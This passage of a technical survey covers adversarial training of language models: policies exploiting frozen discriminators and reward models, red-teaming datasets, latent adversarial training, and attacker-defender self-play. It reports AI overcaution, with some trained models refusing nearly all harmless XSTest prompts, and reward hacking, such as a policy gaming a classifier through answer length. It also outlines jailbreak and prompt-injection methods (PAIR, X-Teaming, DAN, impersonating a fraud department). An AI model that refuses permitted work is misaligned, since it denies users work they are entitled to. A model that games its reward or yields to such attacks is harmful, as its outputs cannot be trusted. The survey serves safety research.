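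The reward rose steadily while the variety of the abstracts fell. After 2,000 steps, 125 of 128 abstracts described the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Their wording differed, but the two published examples both report a 28-day exposure of oysters with an average shell length of 57.2 millimetres. RAL's co-trained discriminator, by contrast, led the policy to write almost entirely biomedical abstracts without a lasting loss of variety. Co-training discourages this kind of convergence because once most generated abstracts are about oysters and hardly any real ones are, the discriminator can use the topic to identify generated abstracts.

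The comparison changed more than whether the discriminator was frozen, because Haiku was also a different model, had no training on the reference abstracts and gave only yes-or-no verdicts. Wiliński and colleagues ran a closer test with PARED. Their frozen classifier rewarded length, and the policy's responses became far too long. By the end, a random demonstration outscored a random policy response only 8% of the time. Perfect imitation would give 50%, so a much lower figure is a warning sign that the policy is exploiting the classifier. When they refitted the classifier, the figure stayed near 54%.

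Removing length from the features nearly closed the quality gap between the policies trained with frozen and refitted classifiers. After SFT, the frozen-classifier policy won 83.7% of comparisons with the original model, and the refitted-classifier policy won 84.6%. A frozen discriminator can therefore work if none of its inputs is easy to exploit, but a developer may not know in advance whether that is the case.

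In principle, a frozen discriminator can be enough. If it is perfect, the reward is its log-ratio and the KL coefficient is $\beta=1$, one policy step from the original model reaches the demonstrators' distribution exactly. In practice $\beta$ is much smaller. The abstracts experiment used 0.05, and at that value the closed-form solution multiplies the relative probability of two answers by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, when their rewards differ by 1. Errors in the reward are amplified in the same way. They are also likely to grow during training, because the frozen discriminator was not trained on the answers the policy moves towards.

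The same problem affects reward models in general. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised policies against the smaller models, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Bai and colleagues got a similar result in their experiment with two halves of a preference data set.

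One response is to search for bad answers that the reward model rates too highly, label them as bad and retrain the model on these adversarial examples. Co-training automates this search, since policy training finds answers that the discriminator overrates and the next update labels them as generated. However, the discriminator's labels record only whether the policy produced an answer, so even good policy answers become negative examples. These labels require no human judgment, but they become less informative about quality as the policy improves. R-AIRL partly avoids this problem by inserting errors into expert solutions, which gives its discriminator some negative examples that are certainly wrong.

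### Whether the opponent has to move

Replay slows the changes in the discriminator's training data. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stops them completely and also drops the discriminator. It collects one answer to each prompt from the student before any training, then briefly trains the student on the teacher's answers with SFT. It then applies DPO, with the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's original answer as rejected. This closely resembles a single round of SPIN.

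Chen, Wang and colleagues used GAD's data, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and GPT-4o as the grader. The scores on held-out chat prompts were:

| Student | SFT | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Across these and three other sets of prompts, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 cases, by 0.9 points on average. Training the 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours instead of 40 on the same hardware, and peak memory per processor fell from 50.4 to 36.6 gigabytes. The GAD scores come from the original GAD paper, so small differences in setup or grading could explain SODA's higher scores, but not such a large saving in time.

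In separate experiments by Wiliński and colleagues, fixed negative examples came close to matching a co-trained discriminator, but only after SFT. Their DPO baseline used demonstrations as the preferred answers and saved policy responses as the rejected ones. After SFT, it won 82.0% of comparisons with the original model and PARED with refitting won 85.8%, with overlapping margins of error. Without SFT, DPO won 46.9% and PARED won 72.1%.

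The negative examples have to come from the student. SODA's score for the Qwen 3B student fell from 49.2 to 48.0 when the rejected answers came from a different small model, and to 47.7 when they were deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini. Replacing the student's original answers with its newer ones also lowered the score, to 48.5 when done at step 100 and 47.8 at step 200. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that the newer answers are too good to serve as negative examples. Another possible cause is the reference model in DPO's loss. If it was still the warm-up model after the replacement, a student that already matched the teacher would minimize the loss by returning to the warm-up model, because the preferred and rejected answers would no longer differ. SPIN avoids this by updating the reference model whenever it collects new answers.

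SODA assumes that the teacher's answer is nearly always better than the student's. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend SODA only for small students, and expect the assumption to weaken for models with around 72 billion parameters or more.

Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, keeps training on the policy's new answers but has no discriminator to train. A frozen copy of the starting model reads each prompt with its answer, and its internal activations at three depths form a feature vector $\phi$. Training brings the policy's average feature vector closer to that of the demonstrations. For $n$ answers to one prompt, with $\phi^*$ as the demonstration's features, the reward for answer $j$ is

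$$r_j=2\,\phi_j\cdot\phi^*-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi_j\cdot\phi_k$$

The first term rewards similarity to the demonstration, and the second penalises similarity to the policy's other answers. The reward therefore adapts to the policy even though the network is frozen. Suppose the expert gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and $\phi$ records which answer was given. If the policy gives each half the time, the average reward is 0.6 for A and −0.6 for B. If the policy switches entirely to A, the average reward becomes −0.4 for A and would be 0.4 for B, whereas a frozen discriminator would still favour A.

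Jelassi and colleagues found that EBFT was more accurate than SFT on coding and translation, and about as accurate as RLVR, without using a verifier. It also predicted held-out demonstrations better than SFT, even though SFT trains directly for that. RLVR made these predictions worse. Although the policy wrote only eight tokens at a time during training, the features of its longer answers also matched those of the demonstrations better. EBFT still has to generate samples and run a second network, so it saves less computation than SODA.

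Damani and colleagues object that EBFT can match only a fixed set of features, whereas a discriminator can learn new ones as the policy changes. Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with SFT and RLVR but not with a co-trained discriminator, so their results don't resolve the objection.

SODA is the better first choice for distilling chat answers into a small model, because GAD takes ten times as long with no clear gain in quality. When demonstrations leave out the reasoning behind an answer, RAL and RARO are better suited, because they train a model to work out an answer before giving it. SODA instead raises the probability of the teacher's text as written, and EBFT compares short continuations of the demonstrations.

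## Training on attacks found by people, by search or in the model's activations

Adversarial training in the safety sense adds attacks to the training data, such as a message to a shop's AI assistant from someone posing as the fraud department. Training against a discriminator does not prepare the assistant for such a message. The main difficulty is finding inputs that make the model fail. Researchers have looked for them by hiring people, by training other models to write them, and by altering the model's activations directly.

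### Minimising the worst loss

The standard objective comes from work by Madry and colleagues on image classifiers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, state it as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the reply the model should give, $\delta$ is a change to the prompt, and $T(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model is unlikely to give $y$. The attacker picks the change with the largest loss, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

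Suppose an attacker can ask the shop's assistant for another customer's address in three ways. A plain request has a loss of 0.1, a claim of authority 0.5 and an invented company policy 3.0. The loss is the negative log-probability of refusing, so the assistant refuses about 90%, 61% and 5% of the time. If the search finds only the first two attacks, the worst loss found is 0.5, although the true worst is 3.0. Any search that covers only part of $T(x)$ gives a lower bound on the worst loss, so a low training loss can mean that the model is robust or that the search was weak.

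Searching all possible text attacks is infeasible. If an attacker can add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 to a prompt, there are more than $10^{90}$ possible additions.

### Prompts written by people and by other models

People were the first source of attacks. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks that people had written against models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, but there was no such trend for plain language models, models prompted to behave well, or models that returned the best of several replies.

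In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the writing of attacks by training a language model to do it with reinforcement learning. A classifier supplied the reward, and the training included a KL penalty.

An attacker trained this way tends to find one tactic that works and repeat it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained an attacker against a fixed defender and sorted its attacks into 35 known tactics. In 86% of the attacks, it wrapped the request in a detailed story. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the same weakness and the opposite one, where the attacker produces new attacks that don't work. To address this, OpenAI has a model brainstorm many separate goals, then rewards the attacker both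 for achieving the given goal and for differing from its past attempts. OpenAI still uses human experts alongside automated attacks.

### A filter for violent stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested how far training on attacks found by people could reduce a classifier's failure rate. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and the classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier was the defender, and it failed when it let such a continuation through.

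The classifier first trained on 166,210 labelled excerpts, mostly harmless. Three rounds of attacks followed:

1. Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier rated as safe. This round added 1,492 labelled examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, which added 12,514 more.
3. Contractors worked with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score. This added 4,904.

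In use, the classifier blocked any continuation it rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. That rule rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but the language model could generate another. Raters preferred the filtered continuations to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

| | Before the attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
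| Time to find a new failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a new failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

After adversarial training, attackers needed twice as long, but the measured failure rate on ordinary text did not change. The sample was too small to show whether the true rate had changed, since two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The strict threshold had already brought the rate that low before any adversarial training.

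The team later concluded that the project had fallen well short of its goal, a system that never let an injury through, and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. Using the tool, one researcher took about 40 minutes to write a continuation that explicitly describes a character's violent death, which the final classifier rated 0.10% likely to contain an injury. With an ordinary 50% threshold, the classifier also labeled more than 99% of the held-out attacks from the third round harmless, though most contained injuries. With 304 million parameters, it was probably too small to learn much from a few thousand difficult examples.

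The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to flag text that looked like a contractor's rewrite, which would not make it better at detecting injuries. This could have happened because many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the team retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool.

### Why a fixed set of attacks wears out

The same thing can happen with any fixed collection of attacks. Once the model gives the right reply to a stored attack with probability 0.99, the loss on that attack is about 0.01, and further training on it changes the model little. Results on the collection don't show whether the model has learned to recognize the harm or only the wording.

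Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2, an earlier method that searches for adversarial additions to requests during training, had learned to refuse requests based on their wording. Most of its training requests were commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". It also answered a dangerous request when it was phrased politely. R2D2 kept searching for new additions, but the model still overfitted because the underlying requests stayed the same.

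Liu and colleagues tested how well training on a fixed set of attacks protects a model against other attacks. Their defender, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, soon became almost perfectly harmless on its training prompts. But on a separate set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, the share that produced harmful replies fell only from 74% to 51%.

One response is to collect new attacks after each round of training. In MART, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2023, an attacker model writes attacks and a target model answers them. Reward models pick out the attacks that worked and the answers that were both safe and helpful. The attacker then trains on those attacks and the target on those answers, and the cycle repeats for several rounds. Later methods update the attacker continuously by reinforcement learning.

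### Attacks that are not made of words

Another response is to change the vectors inside the model instead of searching over words. A language model first converts each token to an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers, and each layer then computes new vectors from the previous ones. Unlike words, embeddings can change by small amounts, and an attack used only in training doesn't have to correspond to readable text.

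This makes the search much cheaper. If $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the embeddings, a small change $\delta$ raises the objective by about $g\cdot\delta$. Among all changes of length at most $\epsilon$, the best is

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

which raises it by about $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$. One backward pass through the model computes $g$ and so shows how to change every number in every embedding at once. A search over words can use the gradient only to suggest replacements, and must then run the model on each candidate to see whether it works.

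R2D2 uses 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to construct one attack, while the method of Xhonneux and colleagues uses 10 of each. On one processor, a training update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with their method.

Their training data consists of harmful requests $x$, each with a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat y$. One update of CAT, the simpler of their two algorithms, works like this:

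1. With the weights frozen, the attacker adjusts the embeddings of the request in ten small steps to make the harmful reply more likely. The change to each token's embedding must stay within the limit $\epsilon$.
2. With the attack frozen, training updates the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
3. The same update includes some SFT on ordinary conversations, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

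Written as a formula, with $\delta^*$ as the attack and $(x_u,y_u)$ as an ordinary conversation, the loss is

$$-\log\pi(y\mid x+\delta^*)+\log\pi(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)-\log\pi(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The middle term can fall without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely, so CAT uses cut-offs to keep training from lowering it too far. The other algorithm, CAPO, avoids this problem by using a preference loss similar to DPO's. It compares how much the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful reply have changed from those under the original model, and moves the difference towards a fixed target. This comparison also keeps the trained model close to the original, so CAPO needs no ordinary conversations.

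### Whether the protection carries over to real prompts

Chat users can enter text but not modified embeddings, so the method is useful only if it also protects against text attacks, but this protection is not guaranteed. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the length of a typical embedding. If two unrelated tokens have embeddings of equal length at right angles, the distance between them is about 141% of that length. Replacing one token with another would therefore usually be a far larger change than any the model trained on.

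Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that the protection carried over to text attacks anyway. One such attack, PAIR, has a language model rewrite a harmful request until it works. PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against one trained with CAT, but it still worked often on two of the other models trained with CAT. None of the three main attacks succeeded against a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model trained with CAPO.

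Each test used only 40 harmful requests, so even if no attack succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The comparison with ordinary training is more convincing. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on Gemma without the attacks, the model became no more robust, so the benefit came from the modified embeddings, not from the extra refusals. Larger values of $\epsilon$ increased robustness but lowered scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

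### Moving the attack to deeper layers

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the vectors computed by later layers. Let $f$ be the layers before the attack and $g$ now stand for those after it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, minimise

$$\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

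The attack here is designed only to make the desired output $y_i$ less likely, not to produce a particular bad behaviour. Deeper layers may represent ideas such as danger or deception more directly than words do, in which case a small change there could trigger a failure even if nobody knows a prompt that causes it.

The results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a mixture of good and bad text, then trained it further on good text while attacking its fourth layer. With one data set, this removed more of the bad text than attacking the embeddings did, for the same damage to good text. With another, the two methods performed alike. In some runs, both methods strengthened hidden behaviours that the researchers had planted. They found that attacking an inner layer was sensitive to the choice of layer and harder to set up than attacking the input. They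 did not test jailbreaks.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a target. It looks for the change that makes a specific harmful reply $\hat y$ most likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big)$$

Training then teaches the model to refuse despite the change. The attacker can alter four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the change to each, but only at the prompt's positions. If it could also alter the reply's positions, it could write the harmful answer directly into the activations.

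Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training of Llama-3-8B with a version that added attacks on both the embeddings and the deeper layers. The first five rows of the table show attack success rates, where lower is better.

| | Original model | Refusal training | With attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
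| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Text addition found by gradient search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Long prompt of examples plus such an addition | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement, except on rewritten requests, where it made the model more vulnerable. The added attacks lowered the success rate in every row where it could still fall, but they also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.6 points. The true success rates may be lower, because the model that graded the replies sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. But Sheshadri and colleagues could still get past the trained model's refusals with handwritten prompts, for example by presenting a question about a weapon as history homework.

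The method used over 700 times fewer passes through Llama-2-7B than R2D2 did. It also used about 36 times less processor time, so a small team could run the training on one processor in under 12 hours.

### Refinements and a negative result

Work since 2025 has mostly tried to make continuous attacks cheaper or harder. MixAT, from 2025, adds some attacks made of real text while keeping the running time close to that of CAT. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the attacks as they are but gives more weight to those that do the most damage. Its method, WARDEN, minimises the worst weighted average of the losses, with a divergence limiting how far the weights may move from equal shares. If that divergence is KL and the limit takes the form of a penalty $\tau$, the weights have the same exponential form as a policy update with a KL penalty:

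$$w_i\propto\exp(\mathcal{L}_i/\tau)$$

For three attacks with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0 and $\tau=1$, the last gets 77% of the weight instead of a third.

Theory partly explains why training on limited attacks can protect against larger ones. WARDEN's paper cites a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training on harmful additions of a given length can protect against additions on the order of the square of that length, so training on 10 tokens might help against roughly 100. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to attacks on embeddings. It analyses a single linear attention layer that learns simple tasks from examples in its prompt, which is much simpler than a chat assistant.

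The evidence is less favourable for prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. *SecPO* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on a fixed set of written injections, then tried six ways of adding ten trainable attack vectors to each example. Injections succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on the fixed text alone, and between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time when the vectors were added. This shows that a search inside the model that takes little compute does not always work better than a good collection of real attacks, though the test covered only one model and one family of attacks, and a rate of 1.8% leaves little room for improvement.

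*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes latent training even more efficient by updating only a small set of added weights. It covers models used as classifiers, so over-refusal in conversation does not arise.

### The cost in refused requests

Liu and colleagues compared their own method with the latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues. One of their tests was XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like the question about killing a Linux process. The table shows the results for two models before and after latent adversarial training.

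| | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of jailbreaks from HarmBench | 25.9% | 2.3% | 27.8% | 2.5% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 92.4% | 0.4% | 94.8% | 55.2% |
| Harmless prompts styled as jailbreaks answered | 98.4% | 82.4% | 99.2% | 88.4% |
| Chat win rate against a reference model | 24.7% | 9.7% | 35.0% | 32.2% |

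Latent training nearly eliminated harmful answers from the Llama model, but the model's compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts fell from 0.924 to 0.004, or one prompt out of 250. It still answered most of the harmless prompts styled as jailbreaks, which are usually long and elaborate. XSTest prompts are short and direct, like the harmful requests used in safety training. The model may have learned to refuse a style of question, as the R2D2 model did.

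The objective itself also encourages over-refusal. Suppose a single number in the activations represents how dangerous a request seems, and the model refuses any request that scores above a threshold of 0.8. Harmful requests score 1.0, and harmless requests that sound dangerous score 0.6. An attacker who can lower the score by 0.3 brings a harmful request down to 0.7, so training must move the threshold below 0.7. If the attacker can lower the score by 0.5, the threshold must drop below 0.5, and the model then also refuses the harmless requests at 0.6.

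Tuning can probably prevent the worst of this. A smaller limit on the attack would leave more room between harmful and harmless requests, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that the limit, the layers and the data all matter a great deal. Their Llama-3-8B answered 99.8% of harmless requests after training with a KL penalty that kept its behaviour on ordinary conversations close to the original. This is consistent with the 0.4%, because the model is slightly older and the test is different. GPT-4 wrote the harmless requests in their test to resemble the harmful ones in style, whereas people wrote the XSTest prompts to provoke mistaken refusals.

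Ordinary conversations are also the wrong data for this problem. They score 0 in the example, so a penalty on them would stay the same as the boundary moved from 0.8 to 0.5. The training data needs harmless requests near the boundary. Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that such data helps. They trained the same Llama model by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, half harmful and half harmless but phrased like harmful ones. They penalized it for refusing the harmless requests and added some SFT on its own replies. The model answered 95.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, but 13.7% of the HarmBench jailbreaks succeeded against it, compared with 2.3% after latent training.

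Adding such borderline requests to latent adversarial training would show whether a model can keep the low attack success rate and still answer harmless questions. Developers who use the method should also test for refusals in conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that benchmarks such as MMLU usually omit chat formatting, so a model that refuses almost every request in a chat can still score well on them.

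## Training an attacker and a defender together

Co-training replaces the fixed set of attacks, or the search inside the model's activations, with an attacker that writes ordinary text and keeps learning. Suppose the shop's assistant stops giving out addresses to people who claim to work in the fraud department. That claim no longer earns the attacker a reward, so it has to find another approach, which the assistant then has to learn to resist.

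### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues built Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. The attacker rewrites requests to make harmful ones harder to recognise and to make harmless ones look suspicious without changing what is requested. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies to it. Each role first writes out reasoning that the other never sees. WildGuard, a safety judge with 7 billion parameters, then decides whether the request and the reply were each harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.

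The defender's reward has two main parts. The first is a fixed amount, added for a harmless reply and subtracted for a harmful one. The second rewards the defender for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and penalises it for doing the reverse. The attacker gets the opposite of both, so it can win by drawing out a harmful reply or by provoking a needless refusal. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, which keeps the defender from winning by refusing everything. Because one set of weights learns from two opposed rewards, the program normalises each role's advantages separately.

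### Why an equilibrium would be safe

Let $r(x,y)$ be the judge's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. A harmful reply scores −1, a plain refusal 0, and a safe and useful reply anything up to 1. If $\alpha$ is the attacker's distribution over prompts and $\pi$ is the defender's policy, the game is

$$\min_\alpha\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\alpha,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]$$

This is a zero-sum game, since whatever one player gains the other loses. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that the judge would then rate the defender's reply to every possible prompt as safe. The proof takes two steps, with $V$ as the average score at equilibrium:

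1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which scores 0. Since switching cannot help it, $V\ge 0$.
2. The attacker could switch to sending one prompt $x$ every time. Since switching cannot help it either, the defender's score on $x$ is at least $V$.

Together these give

$$r\big(x,\pi^*(x)\big)\;\ge\;V\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every prompt }x$$

The result covers prompts that the attacker never actually sends, because the attacker would send any prompt that scored below zero.

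### What the proof assumes

The theorem depends on the judge being right. If WildGuard rates some kind of harmful reply as safe, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it, so training doesn't correct that weakness. To check whether their results merely reflected WildGuard's biases, Liu and colleagues retrained one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and still found an improvement on WildGuard-based tests. This makes simple overfitting to one judge unlikely, but the check can't detect a mistake that both judges share.

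The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but a language model samples its replies. When replies are sampled, the same argument guarantees only their average score. If safe replies to some prompt score 0.5, a defender that gives a harmful reply a third of the time still averages zero. The equilibrium conditions allow this for prompts that the attacker doesn't use.

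Self-RedTeam also rewards both roles for following the reasoning format, and rewards the attacker for keeping a harmful request harmful and a harmless one harmless. Liu and colleagues treat these terms as limits on which policies the players may use, and argue that the proof then applies unchanged. However, one of their example limits is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and the first step of the proof uses a defender that refuses everything. The step still works with a defender that refuses only harmful requests and answers the others safely, but such a defender has to be able to tell them apart, which is the difficult part of the task.

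The main rewards do not quite match the theorem either. Suppose both parts have a weight of 1. The defender loses 2 points for a harmful reply to a request that the judge labels harmful. If the judge labels the request harmless, the defender loses 1 point for the harmful reply but gains 1 for answering, for a total of zero. The attacker gains 2 points in the first case and none in the second. The rewards therefore do little to encourage requests that look entirely innocent, even though these may be the hardest to defend against.

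The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches one. Two players who keep responding to each other's latest move can cycle through strategies without settling. By the end of training, Self-RedTeam's defender gave harmless replies to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts, but an equilibrium requires success against every prompt. The defender fell short of that, since PAIR, a rewriting attack from outside the game, still succeeded against the trained 14-billion-parameter model 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%.

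### What self-play added

The table shows how training affected Qwen2.5-14B. WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of jailbreaks, and their columns give attack success rates. The XSTest column gives the share of harmless prompts that sound alarming that the model answered, and the AlpacaEval column gives its win rate against a stronger model in ordinary chat.

| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval |
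|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4% | 12.2% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Fixed prompts and SFT | 50.5% | 10.4% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and SFT | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.3% | 38.1% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 8.2% | 94.7% | 37.7% |

The SFT here uses replies that the model itself wrote before training, and it preserves chat quality but makes the model somewhat less robust. Without it, self-play cut the AlpacaEval score from 36.9% to 21.0%. The drop is more likely to come from teaching the model to reason in a new format than from the game itself, because training on fixed prompts lowered the score nearly as much and self-play without private reasoning didn't lower it. Removing the private reasoning isn't a general solution, though. Llama-3.1-8B, trained by self-play without SFT, answered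 85.2% of harmless prompts styled as jailbreaks when it reasoned first and only 52.8% when it didn't.

With SFT in both cases, self-play beat fixed prompts on WildJailbreak by 13 points. It is less clear that an adapting attacker deserves the credit. Liu and colleagues describe the baseline as training on static attacks, but its data consisted of plain harmful and harmless requests, so that model never practised on a disguised one. Rewrites from an attacker that never learned might have given some of the same benefit. The starting requests for self-play also came from the WildJailbreak collection. On DAN, which has a different origin, self-play with SFT was no better than fixed prompts with SFT for any of the four ordinary models in the study. (It did help a fifth model, whose safety training had been removed.)

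Attacks spread over several messages still often succeeded after self-play. X-Teaming, which plans a conversation that leads step by step to the harmful request, succeeded for 76% of the goals tested against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 66% after self-play. It succeeded for 80% against the trained 7-billion-parameter model. Self-RedTeam's game ends after one message and one reply, so its defender was not trained to recognize when a longer conversation was leading to a harmful request.

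### Changing what the attacker wins

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against both the zero-sum reward and the shared model. Under a zero-sum reward, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, so it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker can't win this way, because it wins on a harmful request only if the defender complies and on a harmless one only if the defender declines to help.

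AdvGame also trains two separate models, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is not safe to deploy. Sharing weights can also make the attacker less effective. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, the attacker refused about 25% of requests to write an attack, compared with at most about 0.1% for their Qwen models.

The other changes concern how training works. A judge compares two replies and picks the better one, since language models tend to be more reliable at this than at giving scores, and a DPO loss trains on the result. The replies come from a running average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Paulus and colleagues then removed these features one at a time. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

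| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO and single scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| – attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| – judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| – no averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

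The fifth row shows a comparison missing from the Self-RedTeam experiments, training against an attacker that never improves. The defender still became robust, although letting the attacker learn halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak. Comparing replies in pairs and averaging the weights each made a bigger difference than letting the attacker learn. Results from the GRPO version, which Paulus and colleagues consider closest to Self-RedTeam, suggest that the new reward and separate models help mainly on WildJailbreak.

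AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam also held when attackers could adapt to the trained model. One such attack, PAIR, succeeded on 7.2% of requests against AdvGame and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. But AdvGame ran on 16 processors for up to 48 hours, while Self-RedTeam needed only four of the same type for two to four hours. AdvGame also made Llama-3.1-8B too cautious. The share of harmless jailbreak-style prompts the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell from 100% to 94.4%.

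### Weak attackers and repetitive ones

Co-training fails if one side wins all the time. Resisting a clumsy attack is easier than inventing a good one, so a defender that starts against an untrained attacker soon wins almost every exchange. Its replies then all get about the same reward, which leaves almost no training signal because GRPO relies on differences in reward. *AdvGRPO*, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, therefore trains the attacker alone first. Average attack success on WildJailbreak after co-training was 21.8% with this step and 32.1% without it, though results varied a great deal between the three runs.

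Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a strong attacker. An uncensored Qwen2.5-14B broke GPT-4.1 with a single message on 22.5% of harmful requests from a held-out set, while AdvGRPO's trained attacker of the same size succeeded on 79.1%. Training against a stronger attacker also made the defender more robust. When a 7-billion-parameter defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker instead of a 7-billion-parameter one, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. However, the defender also answered fewer harmless jailbreak-style prompts, 88.8% instead of 95.6%.

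A strong attacker can still be of little use for training a defender if it repeats the same few tactics. One way to measure an attacker's variety is to label each attack with its main tactic, compute the entropy $H$ of the labels in bits, and take $2^H$ as the effective number of tactics. An attacker that used five tactics equally often would score 5. Liu and colleagues measured a score of 1.9 for an attacker trained against a fixed defender and 4.6 for one trained by self-play. No tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

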